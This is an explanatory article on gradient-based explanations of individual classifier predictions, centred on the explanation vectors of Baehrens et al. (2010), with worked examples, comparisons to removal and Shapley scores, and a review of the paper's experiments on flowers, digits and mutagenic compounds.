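# Explaining a model's output by its gradient: the explanation vectors of Baehrens et al. (2010) and their extension to other models

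## What does it mean to explain one prediction by a gradient?

A gradient explanation accounts for one output of a machine-learning model by giving, for each input, the rate at which the output would change if that input changed slightly. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed this as a general way to explain classifiers and called the list of rates an explanation vector. They objected that modern classifiers predict well but are typically black boxes. For example, a chemist could learn from such a model that a compound would probably cause mutations, but not which parts of the molecule led to that prediction.

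A classifier is a rule, usually learned from labelled examples, that assigns cases to classes. For example, it might classify an email as spam or not spam, or a compound as mutagenic or harmless. Each case is represented by a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called its features. Many classifiers first compute the probability p(x) that the case belongs to the class of interest, then assign it to that class if p(x) exceeds 0.5. The cases with p(x) exactly 0.5 make up the decision boundary. With two features, the cases are points on a plane and the boundary is a line or curve across it.

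The partial derivative ∂p/∂xᵢ measures how fast p changes when feature xᵢ changes and all the other features stay fixed. It is the value that the change in p divided by the change in xᵢ approaches as the change in xᵢ shrinks to zero. If it is positive, a small increase in the feature raises the probability. The gradient, ∇p, is the list of all the partial derivatives at one point. As an arrow in the space of features, it points in the direction in which p increases fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction.

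A feature attribution explains one output by giving each feature a number for its influence. Gradient scoring is a feature attribution that uses the partial derivatives themselves as the numbers.

### One case or the whole model

Most earlier methods for finding influential features applied to a whole model or dataset. Feature selection, for instance, ranks features by how much they improve accuracy across all the training examples. A local explanation concerns the output for one case, so it can differ from the global ranking even when both are correct.

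Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered over a square, where points inside a right-angled triangle belong to the positive class and points outside it to the negative class. Feature selection would rate the two features, a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, as equally important, which is correct for the dataset as a whole. But near the triangle's vertical edge, moving a point sideways can carry it across the boundary, while moving it slightly up or down doesn't change its class, so the classification there depends almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Along the horizontal edge, it depends on the vertical coordinate. Both coordinates contribute only along the hypotenuse and at the corners. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a model with a smooth class probability, on these points, and its gradients followed this pattern around the triangle.

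Averaging over cases can also hide a feature's effect completely. If raising a feature increases p for half the cases and lowers it equally for the other half, its average derivative is zero, although it affects every prediction. Baehrens and colleagues mention such cancellation as one reason to explain predictions locally.

The gradient at each case correctly describes the model's behavior there, even if the model has a high error rate. Reading the gradient as a fact about chemistry or credit risk requires separate evidence that the model has captured such a fact.

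### A worked example

Take a classifier with two features and the class probability

p(x₁, x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x₁ − x₂))).

The inner part, 2x₁ − x₂, can be any number, and the outer function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The decision boundary is the line x₂ = 2x₁. For the case (1, 1), the inner part equals 1 and p is 0.731, so the classifier assigns the positive class.

The slope of the squeezing function is p(1 − p), here 0.197. The chain rule multiplies that slope by each feature's coefficient, 2 and −1, which gives the gradient (0.393, −0.197). Raising x₁ increases the probability, and raising x₂ by the same amount decreases it about half as much.

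If x₁ rises by 0.1, the gradient predicts that p will rise by 0.039. It actually rises by 0.037, because the curve flattens as p approaches 1. For a step of 2, the same arithmetic gives an impossible probability of 1.52, while the true value is 0.993. The gradient is exact only in the limit of small changes, and its error for larger ones depends on how sharply the model curves near the case.

Because the gradient is a vector, it can also estimate the effect of changing several features at once. The estimate is the sum of each partial derivative times the change in its feature. Raising both features by 0.1 gives an estimated increase of 0.020, close to the actual increase of 0.019. Baehrens and colleagues consider the ability to handle changes in any direction an advantage over methods that vary one feature at a time.

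At the case (3, 1), the probability is 0.993 and the gradient has shrunk to (0.013, −0.007), though the coefficients are the same as before. The features still matter to the prediction, but the case is so far into the positive region that small changes in them barely change the probability. A reader who takes a small gradient to mean that the features are unimportant will therefore be wrong where the model is most confident.

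The gradient also depends on the units of the inputs. If x₁ is a length in metres and we convert it to centimetres, its partial derivative falls a hundredfold, to 0.0039, and x₂ now appears fifty times as influential as x₁, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. For this reason, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) advise normalising the inputs first in *NeuralSens*, which describes software for computing such derivatives.

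### Nudging, removing and sharing out

The question "How much did this feature influence the prediction?" can mean at least three things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in the feature, the removal score measures the effect of removing it, and the Shapley score measures how much it contributes on average when the features are added one at a time. The table gives each formula for a model output f, with the values for the logistic example at (1, 1).

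| Score | Formula for feature i | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | 0.393 | −0.197 |
| Removal score | f(x) − f(x without i) | 0.462 | −0.150 |
| Shapley score | average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders | 0.421 | −0.190 |

In the Shapley formula, S is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

Removal and Shapley scores, unlike the gradient, require deciding what it means for a feature to be absent, because a model with two inputs cannot run on only one. The scores in the table use 0 for a missing feature, so the baseline, or reference input, is (0, 0), where p is 0.5. Averaging over the feature's possible values or retraining the model without it would give different scores.

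The Shapley score for x₁ is its average gain over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding x₁ first raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.881, a gain of 0.381. Adding it after x₂ raises the probability from 0.269 to 0.731, a gain of 0.462. The average is 0.421. The two features' Shapley scores add up to 0.231, which is the difference between the baseline output of 0.5 and the actual output of 0.731. The removal scores add up to 0.312, which does not equal that difference.

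In this example all three scores have the same signs and rank x₁ first, but they can disagree in other cases. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, discuss the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one input is 1. If only one input is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so both removal scores are zero. If both are hidden, the chance of a 1 is 3/4, since three of the four possible combinations give 1. Whichever input is revealed first raises that chance by 1/4, to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each input's average score over the two orders is therefore 1/8.

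The gradient can also miss inputs that the output depends on. OR is defined only on 0s and 1s, so it has no derivative, but the smooth formula x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ matches it on those values and has gradient (0, 0) at (1, 1).

Štrumbelj and Kononenko call the pair of zeros an incorrect explanation, which is fair if the aim is to divide credit for the result between the inputs. But zero is correct for both inputs if the aim is to find a single input to alter to change the result, since changing either one alone would not.

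The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Exact Shapley scores require the model's output for every subset of features, which means over a million subsets for 20 features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's main practical contribution was a way to estimate these scores by sampling. SHAP, a later and widely used method, also uses Shapley scores. Removal takes one extra evaluation per feature if a baseline replaces the missing value. For a model with a known formula, the gradient takes a single differentiation.

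### The recipe

The gradient method, in its general form, has three steps. We choose an output, choose the quantities to vary, and differentiate the output with respect to those quantities at the case being explained.

The output must have a useful derivative. A class label does not, because it is constant on each side of the decision boundary and jumps at the boundary, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere. The class probability is therefore the natural choice for a classifier, but not the only one. In the logistic example, one could instead differentiate the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equals 2x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (2, −1) at every case, including the confident one at (3, 1), where the gradient of p almost vanished. On the log-odds scale, the removal and Shapley scores at (1, 1) are also 2 and −1, because the log-odds are linear and each feature is one unit from its baseline.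 The differences in the table therefore come from the curvature of p.

An explanation can also use the gradient with respect to quantities other than input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups methods that differentiate a model's output with respect to its inputs, methods that differentiate its loss (a measure of its error) with respect to training examples, and methods that use gradients to approximate the effect of modifying the model's internal components. In an argumentation framework, which is a graph of arguments that attack or support one another, the quantities can be the arguments' starting scores.

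### Before 2010

Statisticians had long studied how results respond to small disturbances. The influence function, which Baehrens and colleagues cite as a classical example, measures how much an estimate shifts when a single point is removed from the training data, and analysts use it to find outliers. An explanation vector instead describes how the prediction of a fixed, trained model responds to small changes in the input being explained.

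Neural-network researchers came closer to explaining a single prediction by a gradient. Hashem (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, derived the first and second derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Pizarroso and colleagues recount that other work in the 1990s used the first derivatives to find irrelevant inputs that could be pruned. Pruning is a decision about the whole network, and Baehrens and colleagues wrote that such algorithms in the neural-network literature had taken only this collective view.

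The wider literature had at least one clear exception. In 1991 the software developer Casimir Klimasauskas, in *Neural Nets Tell Why*, explained single outputs by adding a small amount to an input, subtracting the same amount, and dividing the difference between the two outputs by the total change in the input. This is a numerical estimate of the partial derivative. (At (1, 1) in the logistic example, steps of 0.1 give 0.3928 for x₁, against an exact 0.3932.)

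Klimasauskas gives the example of a credit applicant whose score of 0.3 falls short of the 0.5 needed for approval. Ten percent more income would raise the score to 0.60, ten percent lower expenses would raise it to 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting would raise it only to 0.31. Low income is therefore the main reason for the refusal. But ten percent less income would lower the score by only 0.15, half the gain from ten percent more, so a single rate of change can't describe steps this large. Klimasauskas warned that such results hold only for the current inputs and that sensitivity decreases with distance from a border between classes. He suggested larger steps where small ones had no effect.

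Explanation was also an old concern in expert systems, programs meant to reproduce specialist judgement. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) cites a 1980s experiment in which physicians were very reluctant to accept a machine's advice without understanding how it had reached it. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities, such as diseases and symptoms, with probabilities linking them. Henri Suermondt's 1992 system INSITE scored each finding about a patient by how much leaving it out changed the probabilities of the possible diagnoses. If a disease has probability 0.9 with a fever on record and 0.6 without it, his measure, the cross-entropy, is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The score is local because it depends on the particular patient, but it is never negative and does not show whether the finding raised or lowered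 the probability of the disease.

In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko extended omission to classifiers in general. They compared the prediction for a case with the prediction when one feature's value was unknown, and measured the difference in probability, log-odds or information. Retraining the model without each feature would have been slow, so they proposed averaging the predictions over the values the feature might have taken. Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested this method the same year in *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances* and found both merits and shortcomings. They later stressed its failure on redundant features, as in "1 OR 1". To fix this, they examined every subset of features, which led to the Shapley scores of their 2010 paper.

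Chemists arrived at an idea similar to the explanation vector at almost the same time. *Improving Drug Discovery Decision Making using Machine Learning and Graph Theory* (Ahlberg Helgee, 2010) presents a measure that picks out the feature with the largest gradient component at a given compound. Ahlberg Helgee first published the measure in 2009 with Lars Carlsson and Scott Boyer. Baehrens and colleagues had submitted their paper in April of that year. They wrote that their method, unlike the omission methods, handles continuous features without first dividing them into categories and allows any weighted combination of features to change together. They also wanted it to work for any classifier, including those that output only a label and so have no probability to differentiate.

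## How did Baehrens and colleagues define and compute explanation vectors?

Baehrens and colleagues defined the explanation vector separately for an ideal classifier built from the true class probabilities, a trained two-class model that outputs a probability, and a classifier that outputs only labels. The vector is a gradient in all three cases, but the function being differentiated differs, and sometimes the sign does too.

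### The ideal classifier and the trained model

Definition 1 concerns the Bayes classifier, the best possible rule for a given problem. Suppose we knew P(Y = c | X = x), the true probability that a case with features x belongs to class c. The Bayes classifier, g*, assigns each case to its most probable class, and no other rule makes fewer errors on average. The explanation vector of a case x₀ is

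ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g*(x₀) | X = x), at x = x₀.

The explanation vector ζ is the gradient of the probability that the case does not belong to its assigned class. A positive entry means that increasing that feature makes the assigned class less likely. The vector points in the direction in which the probability of that class falls fastest.

The journal paper prints g*(x) in place of g*(x₀), which would let the assigned class change as x moves. The 2009 preprint by Baehrens and colleagues keeps the class fixed, as above. The two versions give the same explanation vector everywhere except on the decision boundary. The journal version has no derivative there, because the probability of being outside the more likely class rises to a sharp peak at the boundary.

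The definition works for any number of classes, but it treats all the classes that a case was not assigned to as one. Suppose that raising a feature makes class B more likely and class C less likely by the same amount, while the probability of the assigned class A stays at 0.6. The entry for that feature is then zero. The vector explains why the case is in A but does not show which class would replace A.

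Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so Definition 1 is a theoretical ideal. For a trained model with two classes, Definition 2 uses the model's own probability p(x) for the positive class:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), at x = x₀.

η is the gradient from the logistic example, and it points towards higher probabilities of the positive class. ζ points out of whichever class the case is in. If the case is in the positive class, the probability of not belonging there is 1 − p, whose gradient is −∇p, so ζ and η have opposite signs. If the case is in the negative class, they have the same sign. At (1, 1) in the logistic example, where the classifier chose the positive class, η is (0.393, −0.197), and applying Definition 1 to the same probability gives (−0.393, 0.197).

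The difference matters most when someone compares explanations across cases. In the logistic example, raising x₁ makes the positive class more likely at every point, so its entry in η is always positive. Its entry in ζ is negative on one side of the boundary and positive on the other, so its average over all cases could be near zero. Baehrens and colleagues used Definition 2 for their toxicity experiment, which compared gradients across thousands of compounds.

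### The gradient of a Gaussian process classifier

Definition 2 requires a differentiable probability. Baehrens and colleagues chose Gaussian process classifiers, which had performed well in drug discovery and whose class probability has an explicit gradient.

A Gaussian process classifier gives each case a hidden score f, which can be any real number, and turns it into a probability with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. For each case, training produces a normal distribution of scores with mean f̄ and variance v, rather than a single score. The variance is larger when few training points are nearby.

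The class probability p is the average of Φ(f) over that distribution. Φ(f) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below f, so the average is the probability that Z − f is negative when Z and f both vary independently. Z − f is normal, with mean −f̄ and variance 1 + v. Therefore

p = Φ(f̄ / √(1 + v)).

Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, give this formula and explain why the normal distribution behind it is only an approximation. Each training label makes scores of the opposite sign unlikely, which leaves a lopsided distribution with no closed form. Laplace's method replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable scores, but these scores lie too close to zero, so the probabilities are too close to 0.5. Baehrens and colleagues used expectation propagation, which is designed to match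 the mean and variance of the true distribution and which Kuss and Rasmussen found more accurate. The explanation vector is therefore an exact derivative of an approximate probability, and a different approximation would change it.

Applying the chain rule to p gives

∇p = φ(f̄ / √(1 + v)) × [ ∇f̄ / √(1 + v) − f̄ ∇v / (2(1 + v)^(3/2)) ],

where φ is the standard normal density, the slope of Φ.

The term with ∇f̄ measures how the mean score changes as the case's features change. The term with ∇v measures how the model's uncertainty changes. Greater uncertainty pulls p towards 0.5, which lowers it where f̄ is positive and raises it where f̄ is negative. On the decision boundary f̄ is zero, so the uncertainty term is zero too. The factor φ shrinks both terms when the model is confident. It falls from 0.399 on the boundary to 0.004 when f̄/√(1 + v) reaches 3.

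For example, let f̄ = 1 and v = 1 for some case, so that p is 0.760. Suppose that raising x₁ increases only the mean score and raising x₂ increases only the variance, each at a rate of 1. The gradient of p is then (0.220, −0.055). The second feature gets a negative score, although it has no effect on the mean, because raising it moves the case into a region where there is less training data. A chemist would be wrong to read −0.055 as evidence that the feature protects against mutations.

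Both terms depend on the kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. Baehrens and colleagues give the example of the RBF kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−w‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. The mean score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, f̄(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and its derivative with respect to feature j is

∂f̄/∂xⱼ = 2w Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xᵢⱼ − xⱼ).

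Each training point adds a component to the vector that points towards that training point if its weight αᵢ is positive and away from it if αᵢ is negative. Distant training points have little effect because their similarity to the input being explained is close to zero.

The variance is v = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k*, where k* lists the similarities between the case and the training points, K contains the similarities among the training points, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of variances from the approximation. With the RBF kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so ∂v/∂xⱼ is −2k*ᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹ ∂k*/∂xⱼ. Seitz (2022), in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*, used the logistic function instead of Φ. This leaves no closed formula, so Seitz approximated the average gradient over the possible score functions.

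The gradient reproduces any fault in the model. On the triangle data described earlier, a classifier with a linear kernel could not follow the triangle's outline, and its explanation vectors misrepresented the triangle in the same way.

### Why the raw output of a support vector machine can mislead

Many classifiers have no probability output. A support vector machine, for instance, computes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

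and assigns the class according to the sign of f. It seems natural to differentiate f instead of a probability. Near the boundary this works well, but with an RBF kernel all the similarities fade to zero far from the training data, and f flattens out at the constant b whichever side the case is on.

Consider one training point of class A at 0 and one of class B at 2, on a line. A support vector machine with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) would learn, up to a constant factor, the function

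f(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2) − exp(−x²/2).

The output peaks near 2.2 and then falls back towards zero. At x = 4 it is 0.135, so the machine still classifies the point as B, but the slope is −0.269. As an explanation, that slope would mean that moving further right, away from A, makes B less likely. But if the two classes are equally common and each follows a bell curve of width 1 around its point, the true probability of B at 4 is 0.998 and still rising.

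John Platt had already proposed, in 1999, turning such outputs into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve to them. Baehrens and colleagues mention this in a footnote and present their own approach as more general. Platt's method would not correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction, because it only multiplies the gradient at each point by a positive number.

### Imitating a classifier that outputs only labels

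When a classifier has no useful gradient, Baehrens and colleagues build a surrogate, a smoother model that imitates the classifier, and differentiate that instead. Building the surrogate requires only the labels that the classifier outputs, so the method also works for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign a case to the majority class among the closest training points. Tree ensembles raise the same difficulty because their output changes in steps.

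The surrogate is a Parzen window estimator, which centers a bell-shaped function on each data point and sums these functions. The procedure for a classifier g is as follows.

1. Apply g to the training points and record the labels it gives them, including the wrong ones, since the aim is to explain g.
2. Place a Gaussian bump k(x − xᵢ), proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), on each training point xᵢ.
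3. Estimate the probability of class c at x as that class's share of the total height of the bumps: p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over the points labelled c, divided by Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all points.
4. Choose the width σ for which the surrogate's most probable class differs from g's label on the fewest test points.
5. Differentiate the surrogate's probability that the case lies outside the class that g gave it.

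The last step is Definition 3. For a test point z,

ζ̂(z) = ∂/∂x p̂(y ≠ g(z) | x), at x = z.

The formula follows the sign convention of Definition 1, so the vector points away from the assigned class. It uses g's label for z, even if the surrogate would assign a different one, so that the vector's direction is consistent with the decision being explained.

Baehrens and colleagues write out the derivative as a difference of two long fractions. It simplifies to

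ζ̂(z) = q(1 − q)(m_other − m_same) / σ².

Here q is the surrogate's probability that z is outside its assigned class. The vector m_same is the average position of the training points in that class, each weighted by the height of its bump at z, and m_other is the same average for all other points. The explanation vector therefore points from nearby examples of the assigned class towards nearby examples of the other classes.

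Class A is again at 0 and class B at 2, with σ = 1 and a test point at 0.5, which the classifier assigns to A. At the test point, the bump on A has relative height exp(−0.5²/2) = 0.882 and the bump on B has relative height exp(−1.5²/2) = 0.325. The estimated probability of B is therefore 0.325/(0.882 + 0.325) = 0.269. Each class has one point, so m_other − m_same is 2, and the derivative of that probability is 0.269 × 0.731 × 2 = 0.393. The derivative is positive, as it should be, because moving right makes the case less like A.

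The surrogate also behaves better at x = 4, where its probability of B is 0.998. The slope there is 0.005, which is positive, whereas the slope of the support vector machine's output was negative.

### How the width changes the explanation

The width affects the result more than the selection rule in step 4 might suggest. In the example with two points, the surrogate's boundary lies halfway between them, at 1, whatever the width. Every σ thus gives the same labels, and counting disagreements cannot favour one over another. The derivative at 0.5, however, varies more than a thousandfold:

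| Width σ | P(B) at 0.5 | Derivative of P(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.055 |

With more data, the labels do constrain the width, because a surrogate with very wide bumps cannot follow a winding boundary, but they still provide little information about how steeply the probability should change. The width affects only the vector's length when there are two training points, but with more it can also affect the direction, because it determines which training points count as near.

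Baehrens and colleagues illustrate the effect of the width σ with a support vector machine trained on points with an irregular class boundary. Choosing the width to minimise the error on the machine's labels gave σ = 0.00069. The explanation vectors were then informative along the boundary and zero inside the class regions. They concede that this result matches the machine most accurately, since its labels are constant inside each region, but suggest that a larger width may be more useful. With σ = 0.1, the vectors inside the regions pointed towards the other class. With σ = 1, the vectors pointed in only two directions, and some pointed the wrong way.

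So the user may have to choose between a surrogate that follows the classifier closely and one that provides an explanation for most cases. Choosing the second means deciding how coarse an explanation should be, and the paper gives no rule for that.

The estimate also gives identical explanations for any two classifiers that agree on all labels. Baehrens and colleagues present this as a sensible property, and it is reasonable for classifiers that output only labels. It is a limitation when the classifiers have internal probabilities. One classifier's probability might climb gradually towards the boundary while the other's jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and Definition 2 would give them very different gradients.

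Baehrens and colleagues warn that fitting the surrogate requires care when there are many features, although the classifier can label any number of artificial training points. They also warn that the estimate assumes the data are stationary, meaning that the cases to be explained come from the same distribution as the training data.

### When the gradient is zero

The gradient of any smooth function is zero at a peak. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters in a horizontal row, where the middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at that cluster's centre, so the explanation vector there is zero in both coordinates, even though the horizontal coordinate alone matters for the classification.

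They propose to use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, in such cases. The explanation vector, scaled to length 1, is the direction in which a very short step most increases the probability of leaving the assigned class. For a short step ε, that increase is approximately

∇P · ε + ½ εᵀHε,

where P is the probability of leaving the class and H is its Hessian. If ∇P is zero, only the second term remains. It is largest when ε points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which P curves upwards most strongly.

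For example, suppose class A is at (0, 0) and class B is at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the Parzen estimate has width 1. At the origin, P is 0.213 and its gradient is (0, 0). The second derivative is 0.671 in the horizontal direction and 0 in the vertical one, so the Hessian correctly identifies the horizontal coordinate as the one that matters. For a horizontal step of 0.5, it predicts a rise in P of 0.084, and the actual rise is 0.082. The rise is the same to the left and to the right. The Hessian can therefore show that a feature matters but not whether to increase or decrease it.

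The sign convention matters again. If A is the positive class and we take the Hessian of p, as Definition 2 would suggest, the signs flip and the second derivatives are −0.671 and 0. The largest eigenvalue is then 0, which belongs to the irrelevant vertical direction. The remedy works only if we take the Hessian of the probability of leaving the assigned class, or choose the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value.

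Later work found that the remedy is hard to apply to the many neural networks that use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The class scores of such a network are piecewise linear in the input, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) calls this the "zero-Hessian" problem and lists several ways around it. One is *SmoothHess* (2023), which computes the Hessian of a version of the network smoothed with Gaussian noise, using only gradients of the original network. Another common approach is to replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before differentiating.

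The problem concerns the raw scores; converting them into probabilities adds curvature. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derived the exact Hessian of a ReLU network's loss. For the predicted class, this loss is the negative logarithm of the class's probability. They proved that if there are many classes and the network is very confident, the Hessian has essentially one important direction, which is almost parallel to the gradient. On 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, explanations with and without the Hessian were nearly the same where confidence was high but differed considerably where it was low.

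The Hessian can be redundant, as it is for the logistic classifier, where the probability curves only along the gradient's own direction, (2, −1), and the second derivatives therefore add no new direction. A small gradient can thus have two causes that need different treatment. At the centre of the middle cluster, the gradient is small because the probability is switching between rising and falling, and the Hessian reveals the relevant direction. In the confident region of a logistic model, the gradient is small because the probability has levelled off near 1, and the Hessian only gives the direction that the gradient already gave.

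Where the probability is completely flat, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero, and Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that neither gives a meaningful explanation. They advised using a Parzen surrogate with a larger width, which can pick up the coarse structure of the classifier at points not too far from a boundary. For future work, they suggested measuring the distance to the boundary or extending Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's omission method, and they expected both to need a lot of computation.

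The same difficulty recurs in recent work on language models. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives to their explanations because a gradient can vanish where a larger change would still affect the output. They illustrate this with the function log(1 + exp(s)), which is almost flat when s is very negative. But at s = −10 the first and second derivatives are both about 0.00005, so neither shows that raising s to 2 would increase the function from nearly 0 to 2.1. Their method also tests a larger change by measuring what happens when a word or word fragment is hidden from the model.

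### Far from the data and near outliers

Explanation vectors for Gaussian process classifiers can also point in odd directions at the edge of the training data. As Kuss and Rasmussen note, the model starts with a probability of 0.5 everywhere, before it is given any labels. Far from the data, it returns to that value. If a case lies in a negative region near the edge, where p is 0.1, moving outwards raises p towards 0.5. The explanation vector therefore points away from the training data, and possibly away from every positive example. Both terms of the gradient contribute, since the mean score rises towards zero and the variance grows.

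Baehrens and colleagues found such arrows in one corner of their triangle example. They argue that the arrows matter little because they are too short to see at normal scale, so the features with the largest partial derivatives are still the right ones to look at. This argument holds for comparisons across many cases, where the tiny values have little effect, but it is less reassuring for someone ranking the features of a single case, because a ranking ignores the vector's length. Reporting the length, or the variance v, with the ranking would reveal the problem.

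Outliers distort the vectors in a different way. When Baehrens and colleagues added two mislabelled points to the triangle data, the classifier's predictions changed around them, and nearby gradients changed direction. They point out that a derivative is more sensitive to such a local change than the prediction is. For example, if an outlier adds a Gaussian bump of height 0.1 and width 0.1 to the probability, predictions change by at most 0.1, but the slope changes by up to 0.61, which is more than the whole gradient in most of the examples above. As they say, the model is already wrong near the outlier, so the gradient describes the model correctly but still misleads anyone who wants to learn about the data.

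To reduce this effect, they propose averaging. Instead of the gradient at the case alone, take the mean of the gradients inside a small hypercube centred on it. With one feature and a window reaching a distance h to either side, the average can be worked out exactly:

(p(x + h) − p(x − h)) / 2h.

Klimasauskas had used this measure in 1991, with steps of size h. In the outlier example, a window with h = 0.3 cuts the largest distortion of the slope from 0.61 to about 0.17. It also spreads the distortion, so that at a distance of 0.3 from the outlier, the error in the slope grows from 0.03 to 0.17. The rest of the explanation may barely change. With A at 0 and B at 2, averaging over the interval from 0 to 1 gives 0.381, compared with 0.393 at the point 0.5.

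Averaging does not help at a symmetric peak, where the slopes on the two sides cancel. It also changes what the vector explains, since the average gradient is the gradient of a smoothed model. The user must also choose the window's size, for which Baehrens and colleagues asked only that it be "appropriately chosen". They did not test the proposal or specify which points in the cube to use, which matters when there are hundreds of features and no grid could cover it. SmoothGrad, a later method for neural networks, averages the gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the input.

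## What did the 2010 experiments show?

Baehrens and colleagues tried explanation vectors on flowers, handwritten digits and chemical compounds. For the flowers and digits, they differentiated a Parzen surrogate fitted to the classifier's labels. For the compounds, they differentiated a Gaussian process classifier's predicted probability and compared the results with what chemists already knew.

### Iris flowers

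The Iris dataset covers 150 flowers from three species, setosa, versicolor and virginica. Its features are the length and width of the petals and of the sepals, the leaf-like parts beneath the petals. Baehrens and colleagues made versicolor one class and combined setosa and virginica into the other. They used 100 flowers to train a classifier that labels a flower by its four nearest neighbours. It misclassified 3 of the training flowers and 4 of the 50 test flowers (8%). The best surrogate had a width of 0.26 and an error of 3%.

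The vectors for both species in the combined class pointed towards versicolor, but from opposite sides. Larger petals would make a setosa flower more like versicolor and smaller petals would do the same for a virginica flower, while the sepals mattered less.

A global ranking could not have given this result. It would list petal size as important without a direction, and averaging the vectors over the combined class could cancel them out. But the case is easy, because a plot of the raw measurements already shows that versicolor petals are intermediate in size. The experiment confirms that the method can recover a visible pattern, which is weaker evidence than recovering a hidden one. Baehrens and colleagues also describe the difference as one of petal area, but this is their interpretation, because the vector contains separate rates for length and width.

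### Turning 2s into 8s

For the digits, Baehrens et al. used scanned 2s and 8s from the USPS dataset. Each image has 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 256 features. They trained a support vector machine on 47 images of 2s and 53 of 8s. It classified all of these correctly and misclassified 5% of a separate test set of 100 digits. The surrogate's predictions differed from the support vector machine's on 2% of the test digits.

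An explanation vector with 256 entries can be displayed as an image. Baehrens and colleagues showed each vector next to its digit, followed by artificial digits made by taking equal steps along the vector towards the other class. For some 2s, the vector consisted mostly of the strokes that an 8 has and a 2 lacks, and adding them turned the 2 into an 8. Other 2s also had to lose some of their strokes. One training image labelled 2 was a dash, included by mistake, but its vector still showed which parts to add and remove.

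The method worked less well on the 8s, some of which never became 2s. Baehrens and colleagues suggest that these lay deep among the other 8s. They also computed the direction only once, at the original digit, so it might no longer have been the steepest at later steps. On the test set the vectors were less distinct. Several 2s did not lead directly to 8s, and the vectors for the 8s mainly pointed toward erasing most of the digit and adding a little at the bottom. The paper does not report how many digits changed class.

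The images are also weaker evidence about the support vector machine than they seem. The machine made no training errors, so the labels used to build the surrogate were the true ones, and the surrogate's width came from cross-validation on the same training digits. Any other classifier with no training errors would therefore have produced exactly the same explanation for a correctly classified digit. The images show how 2s and 8s differ in the data, but not whether the machine relied on those differences. The explanation would have depended more on the machine if the surrogate had also included many artificial digits labelled by the machine, a possibility Baehrens and colleagues mention.

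### Mutagenic compounds

The largest experiment concerned the Ames test, which checks whether a compound causes mutations that restore the ability to make the amino acid histidine in bacteria that have lost it. The group had already published Ames results for 6,512 compounds. They described each compound by its counts of 142 substructures, such as a nitro group attached to an aromatic ring.

Baehrens et al. trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested it on the other 4,512. The area under the ROC curve was 84%, which means that the model gives a randomly chosen mutagen a higher probability of being mutagenic than a randomly chosen non-mutagen 84% of the time. The Ames test results used to label the compounds contain errors. Webb, Hanser and colleagues (2014), in *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning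 models*, put the reproducibility of Ames data at 80–85%.

Baehrens and colleagues then computed the explanation vector of every test compound and looked at the entries for 15 substructures with known effects. Ten were toxicophores, which tend to make compounds mutagenic, and five were detoxicophores, which counteract certain toxicophores. Both lists came from a 2005 paper by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi. Nine of the ten toxicophores had mostly positive gradients, and all five detoxicophores had mostly negative ones.

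They also ranked all 142 features by their mean gradient over the test compounds, with the most positive first.

| Substructures | Rank out of 142 |
|---|---|
| Aromatic nitro, aromatic amine, aromatic nitroso, aliphatic nitrosamine, epoxide, aziridine, azide, aromatic hydroxylamine, aliphatic halide | 19 on average |
| Aromatic nitrosamine | 81 |
| Sulfonamide, sulfonic acid, arylsulfonyl, aliphatic carboxylic acid, aromatic carboxylic acid | 138 on average |

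Features chosen at random would have an average rank of 71.5. The detoxicophores rank almost as low as possible, since the last five places average 140.

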